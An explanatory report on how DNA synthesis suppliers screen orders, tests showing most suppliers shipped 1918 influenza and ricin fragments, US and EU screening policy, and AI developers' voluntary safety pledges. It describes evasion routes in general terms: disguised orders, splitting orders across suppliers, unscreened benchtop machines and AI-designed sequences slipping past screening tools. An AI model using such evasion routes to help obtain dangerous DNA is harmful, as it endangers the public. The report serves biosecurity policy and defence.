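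## How DNA suppliers screen orders, and what tests of them found

Machines build synthetic DNA from a sequence the customer supplies, without a sample of the organism the sequence comes from. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, study genes and design cancer treatments. It could also be used to make a dangerous virus, so many suppliers check orders before shipping them. The leading companies began doing this in the 2000s, before any law required it, and they provide an unusually long record of private firms making supply depend on safety rules.

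### From order to shipment

A customer enters a string of the four DNA letters on a supplier's website and pays. Short single strands, called oligonucleotides, can arrive within 24 hours, and gene-length pieces take about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) wrote that report after workshops with suppliers, researchers and US officials.

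The supplier's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. The supplier also checks the customer's name, institution and address, and looks for warning signs such as a post office box. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert works out what the ordered DNA does and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, sometimes by contacting the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The supplier then ships the order or refuses it. In the United States it may also report a suspicious order to the FBI.

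The expert is needed because dangerous microbes share many ordinary "housekeeping" genes with harmless ones, so a match is often no sign of danger. Even a match with a dangerous virus usually has an innocent explanation. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an order for 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The American supplier Blue Heron received the order in July 2009 from a Japanese government laboratory, which wanted two genes for the virus's coat proteins, presumably to develop a vaccine. Blue Heron reviewed the order and filled it. By then the company had found many pathogen sequences in its orders, but never a customer with malicious intent.

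The policy consultant Sarah Carter also says, in Gerhard's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, that the industry's flagged customers almost always turn out to be legitimate. This makes screening hard to judge from its results, because if almost nobody tries to buy DNA for an attack, a supplier that screens badly will have the same record as one that screens well.

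### The two codes of 2009

In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered part of the smallpox genome by post. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive. In 2007 five German companies formed another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), and by mid-2008 they had drafted a code of conduct for screening.

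In mid-2009 the two largest gene suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and GENEART of Germany, proposed a cheaper way to screen orders. Software would compare each order with a list of sequences linked to virulence, and no human expert would examine the close matches. Other companies objected that this was weaker than their existing screening, and by September the plan's supporters had backed down. Had it gone ahead, firms that still employed experts would have paid for reviews that their two largest competitors had given up.

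The IASB finished its code that November at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis*, suppliers that adopted it had to determine whether the sequence of every synthetic gene they sold was associated with a pathogen. All five members endorsed the code, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai soon followed. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, who had helped develop the code, planned to invite the rest of the industry to join. In Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, he compared the situation to a standards war and said that "if enough people do that, the war will be over."

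Too few companies agreed to the code. Blue Heron and GENEART declined because it left important technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. Two weeks after the workshop, they joined DNA2.0, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five companies had written its protocol in private, and smaller firms worried that they would have no say in how the protocol developed.

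The industry still ended up with the stricter screening rules rather than the cheaper method. The IGSC protocol kept human review and differed from the IASB code only in minor details, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The two groups differed more in how they would check that companies followed the rules. The IASB planned to certify suppliers every year and was considering sending them fake orders for pathogen sequences. The IGSC's founding announcement, *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, promised no outside inspection. Suppliers must show that they can screen orders before they join the IGSC, but they don't have to pass another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

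### What the protocol requires

The first IGSC protocol required members to screen the complete sequence of every gene they sold and the proteins it might produce. They had to check each customer and keep records for at least eight years. They also had to reject any order that encoded an infectious virus or working toxin on the US list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates as possible weapons. If an order matched only part of a select agent, or another pathogen, an expert reviewed it and looked more closely at the customer.

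The US government published draft guidance in the same month. It recommended flagging an order when the closest match in a public database was a select agent. At a scientific workshop in January 2010, critics said this method would miss dangerous microbes that were not select agents, such as the SARS virus. One participant warned that companies wanting cheap screening would adopt it and others would have to follow to stay competitive. The final guidance kept the method, but IGSC members continued to have a person assess the full list of matches.

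DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall judged in *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (2017) that the consortium's procedures went beyond the government's. By then the consortium's database drew on control lists from the United States, Europe and the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The consortium updated its protocol in 2017, announcing that the new version would help suppliers meet requirements for evaluating sequences, vetting customers and handling data (SynBioBeta, *Bioeconomy Policy*, 2018). The government did not revise its guidance until 2023, when it cut the length of sequence that suppliers should be able to check from 200 letters to 50.

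### Where the 80% figure comes from

The IGSC grew from five members in 2009 to 11 in 2017 and 23 in 2022. New members included BGI of China and Bioneer of South Korea. The British and American governments got a much weaker response when they asked companies to report nanomaterials, but DNA suppliers had more reason to volunteer. DiEuliis and colleagues say the IGSC's founders were uncertain about their legal liability if someone used their products in a biological weapon, and GENEART's chief executive said the industry's growth depended on "an impeccable safety record".

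Writers often say that IGSC members account for 80% of the market. The number dates from the launch in November 2009, when the five founders estimated that they represented about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009) attributed the figure to them with the words "according to the companies". DiEuliis and colleagues gave the same percentage in 2017 for the market share of 11 companies. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an estimate of the share of all DNA synthesis that members monitor.

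Shares of capacity, sales and all DNA made are different quantities, and it is unlikely that all three stayed at 80% while the industry changed so much. Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch* calls the corresponding 20% for non-members "little more than an educated guess". Jaime Yassif, who led biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, said in the same article that nobody really knew.

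Estimates for China are no firmer. *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) quotes a figure of about 40% for Chinese suppliers' share of the global market. Of the roughly 200 companies that supply gene-length DNA, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. If IGSC members had 80% of the global market and Chinese suppliers had 40%, with both figures measuring the same thing, IGSC members would have to make at least half of China's sales, because only 20% of the market would lie outside the consortium. That is possible, since the Chinese supplier BGI is a member, but the inference depends on two rough estimates.

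Membership looks less reassuring when counted by company, because the 23 members make up a little over a tenth of about 200 suppliers. Market share better measures how much ordinary trade is screened, but a buyer trying to avoid screening needs only one willing supplier, however small.

### The test of 38 suppliers

In 2023 Edison, Toner and Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered DNA from 38 suppliers to see who would ship it, a test similar to one the IASB had considered in 2009. The orders contained fragments of the influenza virus that killed more than 50 million people in the 1918 pandemic, and many also contained fragments of the gene for the poison ricin. Esvelt told a US Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (2024) that the FBI had approved the test.

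The researchers disguised the orders in ways that a supplier following the US guidance of the time should have been able to detect. The customer's details should also have prompted suppliers to ask questions, because the name was a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and the organisation was a nonprofit that did desk work and had no laboratory.

Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped fragments. One type of order went to 25 firms outside the IGSC, and 24 of them shipped. A different type went to the other 13 firms, and 12 of them shipped. Only one of the 36 asked the customer for proof of authorisation. It had noticed the ricin but shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

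Law enforcement officials then indicated that they would talk to the suppliers. Several weeks after those conversations should have taken place, the researchers placed new orders with eight American firms outside the IGSC, this time without disguising what they were ordering. All eight firms shipped the orders, and none asked for authorisation, checked the customer's identity or reported the order to the authorities.

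Neither the researchers nor the suppliers broke the law, because US rules on select agents covered DNA that could by itself produce an agent, but not fragments of that DNA.

### Whether the firms missed the sequences or shipped them knowingly

The first round of the test could not show whether most suppliers had failed to recognise the DNA or had recognised it and shipped it anyway. Better software would solve only the first problem. Several IGSC firms later told the researchers that they had detected the controlled sequences but shipped the fragments because each was legal and harmless by itself. They said that if they asked for authorisation, they would lose customers to less careful firms.

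This reply is plausible, because a rival could fill the same order without penalty. But it also serves the companies' interests, and the test did not measure how many customers they would lose. The eight firms' conduct in the second round is harder to excuse, because any working screening system should have recognised undisguised fragments. They either did not screen for the fragments or did nothing about what they found.

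The "36 of 38" result also doesn't show whether suppliers would have shipped a complete virus, because the researchers did not order one. The IGSC protocol requires members to refuse such orders. The researchers tested no Chinese suppliers. A buyer with the right fragments would still have to turn them into a live virus. Esvelt has estimated that perhaps 30,000 scientists could build a pandemic influenza strain if someone made the DNA for them. The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks far fewer have the skills. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

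The IFP writers, who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, call the test's method "hotly debated". They say they have seen evidence from three other studies, all unpublished for security reasons, that also found screening inadequate. Outsiders cannot assess those studies, but if several teams using different methods reached the same conclusion, a flaw in one team's design is unlikely to explain it.

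DNA suppliers have had few ways to find out how well they screen orders. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, then chair of the IGSC's board, told Popular Science that the industry had no certification and no outside body to check a company's system. At EBRC workshops in 2024, suppliers and software developers supported creating standard test sets, which would let a company run known sequences through its system and count the errors. An IGSC working group has built a prototype, described in *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*, by having four software developers screen the same sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. Test sets check only the software, so finding out whether a company ships an order despite a correct warning takes a test with real orders.

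### Orders spread over several suppliers

Even a supplier that screens perfectly sees only its own orders. If a customer buys one fragment from each of several companies, each company sees a single piece that may have many innocent uses. A shared record of orders would solve this, but customers regard their sequences as trade secrets and would not want competitors or foreign governments to see them. The list of dangerous sequences is also sensitive, because someone who knew exactly which sequences the software flags could design orders to evade it.

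SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, lets suppliers check their orders against a shared database while keeping both the orders and the database secret. Esvelt helped develop it, so he has an interest in both the test that revealed the problem and the remedy, though the system makes no profit.

Its developers build a database by cutting the sequences of controlled organisms into short, overlapping stretches, adding variants that would probably still work, and removing every stretch that also occurs in harmless DNA. The software then checks orders for exact matches to the database, so no expert has to decide whether an order looks more like a pathogen or something harmless.

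To keep an order private, the supplier scrambles it with the help of separate key servers. In simplified form, let M be a number that stands for one stretch of the order. The supplier multiplies M by a random number r and sends rM to the servers, which multiply it by a secret key κ and return κrM. The supplier removes r and sends the result, κM, to the database, which holds the controlled stretches scrambled with the same key. Identical stretches produce identical results, so the database can report a match without seeing the order. With ordinary numbers, the supplier could divide κM by M and learn the key. SecureDNA does the calculation on elliptic curves, where nobody knows a practical way to recover the key.

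The key is the weak point, because anyone who had it could scramble every plausible stretch of DNA and compare the results. The system therefore splits the key among five servers, so that any three are needed to process a request, and changes the shares every week or two. To get the key, an intruder would have to break into three servers between changes.

The database can also log which controlled stretches of DNA suppliers have received orders for. If orders for pieces of one virus accumulate across several companies, SecureDNA could alert the suppliers or the police, and the suppliers could demand authorisation before shipping the remaining pieces. The log records the supplier but not the customer, which protects privacy but might make several laboratories studying the same virus look like one suspicious buyer.

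Baum and colleagues propose a digital permit for legitimate researchers, which a biosafety officer approves and the customer submits with the order. A laboratory could then buy the DNA it has permission to use from any participating supplier without answering the same questions each time. This would reduce the loss of customers that the IGSC firms complained about.

The log can detect split orders only if most suppliers use the system. SecureDNA also cannot stop a supplier from ignoring its results. It gives the supplier a signed, dated record of each check, which an honest supplier could show to a regulator or a court, but this doesn't prevent a dishonest one from screening only some of its orders. IFP reports early work on a separate clearinghouse in which suppliers would pool information about split orders, and considers this as much a problem of coordination as of technology.

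### What screening costs

For years the main argument against screening was its cost. Synthesis became cheaper while checking an order cost about the same, so screening made up a growing share of suppliers' costs. According to DiEuliis and colleagues, most of the expense of checking sequences came from ambiguous orders that a trained person had to assess. Diggans said a company that invested little in security had "an unfair competitive advantage".

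Free software has removed much of this cost. Baum and colleagues calculate that most suppliers could run one free program, SecureDNA, on a single $2,000 desktop computer, and the SecureDNA foundation's own servers would cost $15,000 to $30,000 a year. Another free program, the Common Mechanism, comes from the same project as *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which lists the cost of developing tools among the barriers to screening.

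False alarms were rare, at least in SecureDNA's own trial. Its developers ran the system on more than 150,000 sequences that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made for customers. It would have refused 0.27% of them. Most of those came from controlled or potentially pandemic organisms, and the customers would have needed a permit. Thirty were false alarms, or about one in 5,000 of the sequences tested, and all of them came from strains or mutants of related viruses that were missing from the public database. The developers estimate that this would mean about four wrong refusals a day worldwide, compared with about 50 legitimate requests for authorisation. They found that the system missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample. These were ordinary orders, however, so the trial is weaker evidence of how the system would perform against someone trying to fool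 it.

Checking the customer costs more than checking the sequence. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted process cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210. For a customer who places a single order, the human check would add about 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check about 0.6% to 1.7%. The added cost per order is smaller for regular customers, because the supplier does not have to repeat the full check each time.

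Cheap tools weaken the claim that companies cannot afford to screen, but a company can still lose sales by delaying or questioning an order. Edison and colleagues report that some suppliers declined to use even free, private screening tools until France publicised a legal requirement. Many in the industry would prefer a rule that binds their competitors too. Esvelt told the Senate that the IGSC had asked Congress to regulate it, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry support as one reason mandatory screening has recently gained political momentum.

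### Whether partial coverage is worth having

IFP argues that screening is still useful even if one supplier is careless, contrary to a common view. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars were protected. A buyer who does not know which DNA suppliers screen similarly risks attracting an investigation.

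How well screening works depends on the risk of arrest, as a calculation with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, as IFP hopes will happen by 2030, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being stopped (0.8 × 0.9) and a 28% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If failure has no consequences, the buyer can keep trying and will eventually succeed. If half of all failed attempts lead to arrest, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or about 44%, and some people would be deterred from trying. But if the buyer can identify a supplier that does not screen, the chance returns to 100%.

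IFP's own model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, also depends on keeping buyers uncertain about which suppliers screen. In the model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and the benefit rises quickly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers take part. Voluntary schemes work against this uncertainty because they reward careful companies by naming them. The IASB planned to give its members a seal for their websites, and a customer who can look up the careful suppliers can also work out which others to try. The comparison with car theft is therefore weaker for DNA than IFP suggests, unless screening becomes so common that buyers can no longer safely assume that a company outside the IGSC doesn't screen.

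Buyers can also get DNA without going through the gene suppliers. Up to five times as many companies make short strands as make gene-length DNA, and the IGSC's rules were developed around genes. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site, and most of these do not screen what their users enter. One manufacturer, DNA Script, sells its printers only to approved customers and has designed them to work only with its own kits and chemicals. It can therefore stop supplying a customer who already has the machine, much as the Foresight drafters imagined doing with an artificial "vitamin". There are still few such machines, and IFP argues that building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of devices later.

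## DNA screening as a condition of research funding and law

In 2010, the US government began advising DNA suppliers to screen their orders. For well over a decade, suppliers could ignore this advice without losing customers, including laboratories that depended on government grants. Since 2024, the government has tried twice to make screening a condition of research funding. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are also considering laws that would require every supplier to screen orders.

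### Voluntary guidance from 2010

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the funding condition to 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended tying research money to the use of suppliers that screened. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, reasoning that it would be easier to update than a law and would not need a new regulatory system. The guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in October 2010, did not require even federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that followed it.

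A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that most suppliers complied anyway. It also noted that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of American customers for double-stranded DNA, so restricting where they could buy it would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen. The compliance finding looks optimistic given the 2023 test, in which almost every supplier shipped the fragments. The IGSC called that test misleading, saying the suppliers knew the orders were linked to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

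Two states acted before the federal government. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, but its sponsors withdrew it after a technology trade group objected to rules that differed from state to state. California passed a milder law in 2022 that required one of its two public university systems, and requested the other, to write purchasing guidance favouring suppliers with safeguards. The University of California's guidance recommends that buyers ask suppliers to fill in an attestation form, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*.

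### The 2024 framework and its suspension

In April 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, made the federal advice a condition of research funding. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which Executive Order 14110 had required, allowed federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from suppliers that followed the framework. The suppliers had to screen orders, check the customers behind any worrying orders, report suspicious purchases and keep records for three years. At first they had to detect dangerous sequences of 200 letters or more, and the minimum length would have fallen to 50 from October 2026.

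A supplier qualified by attesting that it complied, either in a statement on its website, such as Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, or in one sent to the customer and the funding agency. Under Executive Order 14110, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was to work out how to assess compliance, and the Department of Homeland Security was to develop stress tests. According to Epstein and colleagues, neither agency had done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

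The purchasing rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. Epstein and colleagues describe the order as rescinding the framework, while ASPR's official notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, says only that agencies "will revise or replace" it. The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime some researchers were unsure whether even the voluntary guidance still applied, because they thought the suspended framework had cancelled it. A new president could remove the condition without legislation because the government had created it without a new law.

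### The policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, only from approved "Adherent Suppliers". HHS will keep the public list of these suppliers in coordination with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions.

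The policy covers orders as short as 50 letters. Suppliers must submit covered orders to a screening service that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The phase-in period lasts 340 days and ends in October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science.

The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test both the screening services and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

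A grantee that breaks the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

All this depends on NIST, which may not get the money to do it. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University said the agency had a great deal to do in a short time. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to delay the purchasing rule or go back to trusting suppliers' own statements. But NIST has already spent several years developing benchmarks for screening software, and Hopkins considers the results encouraging.

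### How a funder disciplines suppliers

The policy puts pressure on suppliers through their customers. The government threatens to withdraw a laboratory's grant if it buys from unapproved suppliers, so the laboratory stops buying from them, and the suppliers seek approval to keep its business. This can influence companies the government has no power to regulate. A Chinese or German supplier that wants to sell to an American university has to meet the same conditions as one in California.

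An example with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive might be. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of sales before screening, and screening costs 2 cents per dollar. If half its sales go to federally funded laboratories, losing them would cost it 10 cents per dollar of total sales, while screening every order would cost 2 cents. The supplier would therefore make more by screening every order than by losing its federal business, provided that business is more than a tenth of its sales.

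The supplier could save more by screening only the orders the policy covers, at a cost of 1 cent per dollar of total sales. NTI notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone but do not have to. Whether private buyers face screening therefore depends partly on whether a supplier finds it easier to run one process for everyone. Cheap software makes a single process more attractive, but questions and delays may annoy private customers.

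Hopkins estimates that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and cites an estimate that the federal government funds 75% of American life-science research. If federally funded researchers also made 75% of American purchases, the policy would directly cover about 23% to 30% of world purchases. The true share is probably lower, because pharmaceutical companies are also major buyers. Few large suppliers would want to give up that much business, but a small one could survive on sales to other customers.

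### Buyers and machines outside the policy

Screening conditions attached to research grants do not bind buyers who have no grant, so privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still use any supplier willing to serve them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Someone planning an attack could also pay privately. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little commercial reason to screen them, since it has no federal business to lose.

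The policy also does not cover sales to customers abroad who have no American funding. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Many operate in low- and middle-income countries whose governments have not yet considered the problem.

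Under the new policy, a benchtop synthesiser bought with federal money must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the rule applies only to new machines. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that many older ones were already in use and could be misused. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines.

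Very short strands are another gap. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for Sentinel Bio, says that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own because methods of joining short strands have improved. Edison and colleagues want controls on fragments as short as 30 letters, below the policy's limit of 50, with simple electronic registration for legitimate researchers. A lower limit would cover many more suppliers and orders, and shorter sequences are more likely to match harmless DNA by chance.

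Gronvall also noted that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising it from scratch. She supports screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against a pandemic of any origin.

### The French rule on DNA fragments

In France, an order of April 2023 regulates certain pieces of DNA longer than 500 letters from controlled microbes and toxins, regardless of who pays for them. Anyone who breaks the rules can face criminal liability.

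Edison and colleagues report a sharp rise in the use of screening tools after France publicised the rule in 2024, but only among suppliers with French customers. Those suppliers had earlier turned down even free tools. The researchers call this a natural experiment showing that a legal duty can succeed where voluntary measures fail.

The comparison with other suppliers strengthens this observation because the American framework also appeared in 2024. If that framework had caused the change, suppliers without French customers should have adopted the tools too. But Edison and colleagues do not say how many suppliers changed their practice or how many they compared them with. Suppliers with French customers may also differ in other ways, such as selling more in Europe and expecting stricter rules there. Esvelt works on SecureDNA, so he is well placed to see who adopts it, but he also has an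 interest in the finding.

A supplier may adopt a screening tool without acting on its warnings. The French rule also has a large gap, because it does not cover fragments as short as those the researchers bought in their 2023 test.

### Laws that would bind every supplier

In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the United States to screen for dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences. The government would regulate companies directly, even if none of their customers had a grant. Hopkins calls it the first bipartisan bill to require screening by the private sector and says it contains a concrete enforcement mechanism.

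Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, when NTI urged its sponsors to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text. NTI wants the combined bill to give Commerce one year to issue binding rules and to require a review every two years, compared with every four years under the November policy.

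The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would make screening compulsory for all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the European Union. It also covers benchtop synthesisers. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. For a company with sales of €100 million, the maximum fine would be €5 million, far more than the cost of running free screening software. Hopkins expects the Act to be adopted in 2027.

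Britain has so far relied on guidance. Its October 2024 document asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and have regular customers update their details every 18 months, but suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it. The guidance also lacks the funding condition used to enforce the American policy.

### Why suppliers and AI companies support a mandate

In June 2026 an open letter called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

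Suppliers that already screen DNA orders want a law requiring all suppliers to do so, because rivals that don't screen have lower costs. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has raised the same problem. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also asks for a single national standard to replace conflicting laws, and argues that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know orders can be traced.

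AI companies have a different reason to support the mandate. Their models may help a user design a dangerous sequence or solve problems in the laboratory, but the user still needs the physical DNA, so a check at the supplier could stop some misuse that an AI company had failed to prevent. Edison and colleagues write that developers of AI tools for biological design already assume that better protections will be in place. The mandate would also cost AI companies very little, because DNA suppliers and their customers would do the checking.

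### Cost, small suppliers and outdated lists

Even with free software, a supplier has to check customers, keep records and have someone look into flagged orders. Esvelt supports the November policy but expects it to create a huge amount of work for university biosafety officers, according to 王.

Fixed costs are hardest on small suppliers. Hopkins warns that rules could entrench the largest companies, which can more easily afford to comply and may have more influence over what the rules require. A small supplier could avoid the cost of building its own system by buying screening from a specialist company, though it would still have to follow up on the results. Clear public standards from NIST would make it easier to tell which services work.

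Epstein and colleagues report that some critics think screening is largely for show because research institutions already supervise their scientists. This objection is stronger against the funding condition than against a general law. Federally funded laboratories are among the most closely supervised buyers, while a law covering every supplier would also reach buyers whom no institution supervises.

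Deciding which sequences to list as dangerous is technically difficult. In 2010 HHS declined to compile a wider database because scientists could not reliably tell from a sequence whether it would be harmful. The final version of the 2024 framework covered only genes that came from regulated organisms and were known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This would have reduced false alarms, but it left out harmful genes that scientists had not yet identified.

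AI makes such lists easier to evade. In October 2025 a team that included researchers from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers showed that AI-assisted protein design could get dangerous sequences past some screening tools. The team then helped develop a software patch, and the patched tools missed only 3% of the malicious orders in a second attempt. A purchasing rule could require suppliers to install these patches if NIST keeps its tests up to date. Joshua and colleagues still expect screening to work, but say they would give it lower priority if new technology made it much less reliable.

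## The safety commitments AI developers have already signed

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have signed four sets of safety promises with governments, two of them in the autumn of 2026. A developer that broke a promise would still get its chips and keep its cloud account, so it would risk little beyond its reputation. The promises show what a supplier could plausibly ask a developer to sign, and how well developers keep their word when their access to chips and cloud compute doesn't depend on it.

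### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies made eight commitments. They would test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and tell governments and each other what they learned about risks. They would guard unreleased model weights against theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would develop ways to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

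The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any model then released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the government changed this for the September signers to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without having to do anything. Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming anyone to audit the companies or hold them to account.

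### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. This more international group included Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. By February 2025 Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, had brought the total to 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which make some of the most widely used Chinese models, did not sign.

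Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This pledge goes further than any other, but each company sets its own limit and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

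METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 had signed in Seoul. Ten months after the deadline, the other eight signers had still not published a framework, which was the easiest of their promises to keep.

### The two pledges of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The companies were already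 taking some of the agreed steps or had previously promised to, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor, form a safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

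Nvidia signed as a model developer and made no promise about its chip customers. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign.

Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models on its website. Accounts differ on the number of signers because the list changed overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, and neither list includes Nvidia or Amazon.

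Developers who signed in Paris promised to disclose known risks, to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signers also promised to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", a promise that has force only where a government has set such standards. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and the French campaign group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

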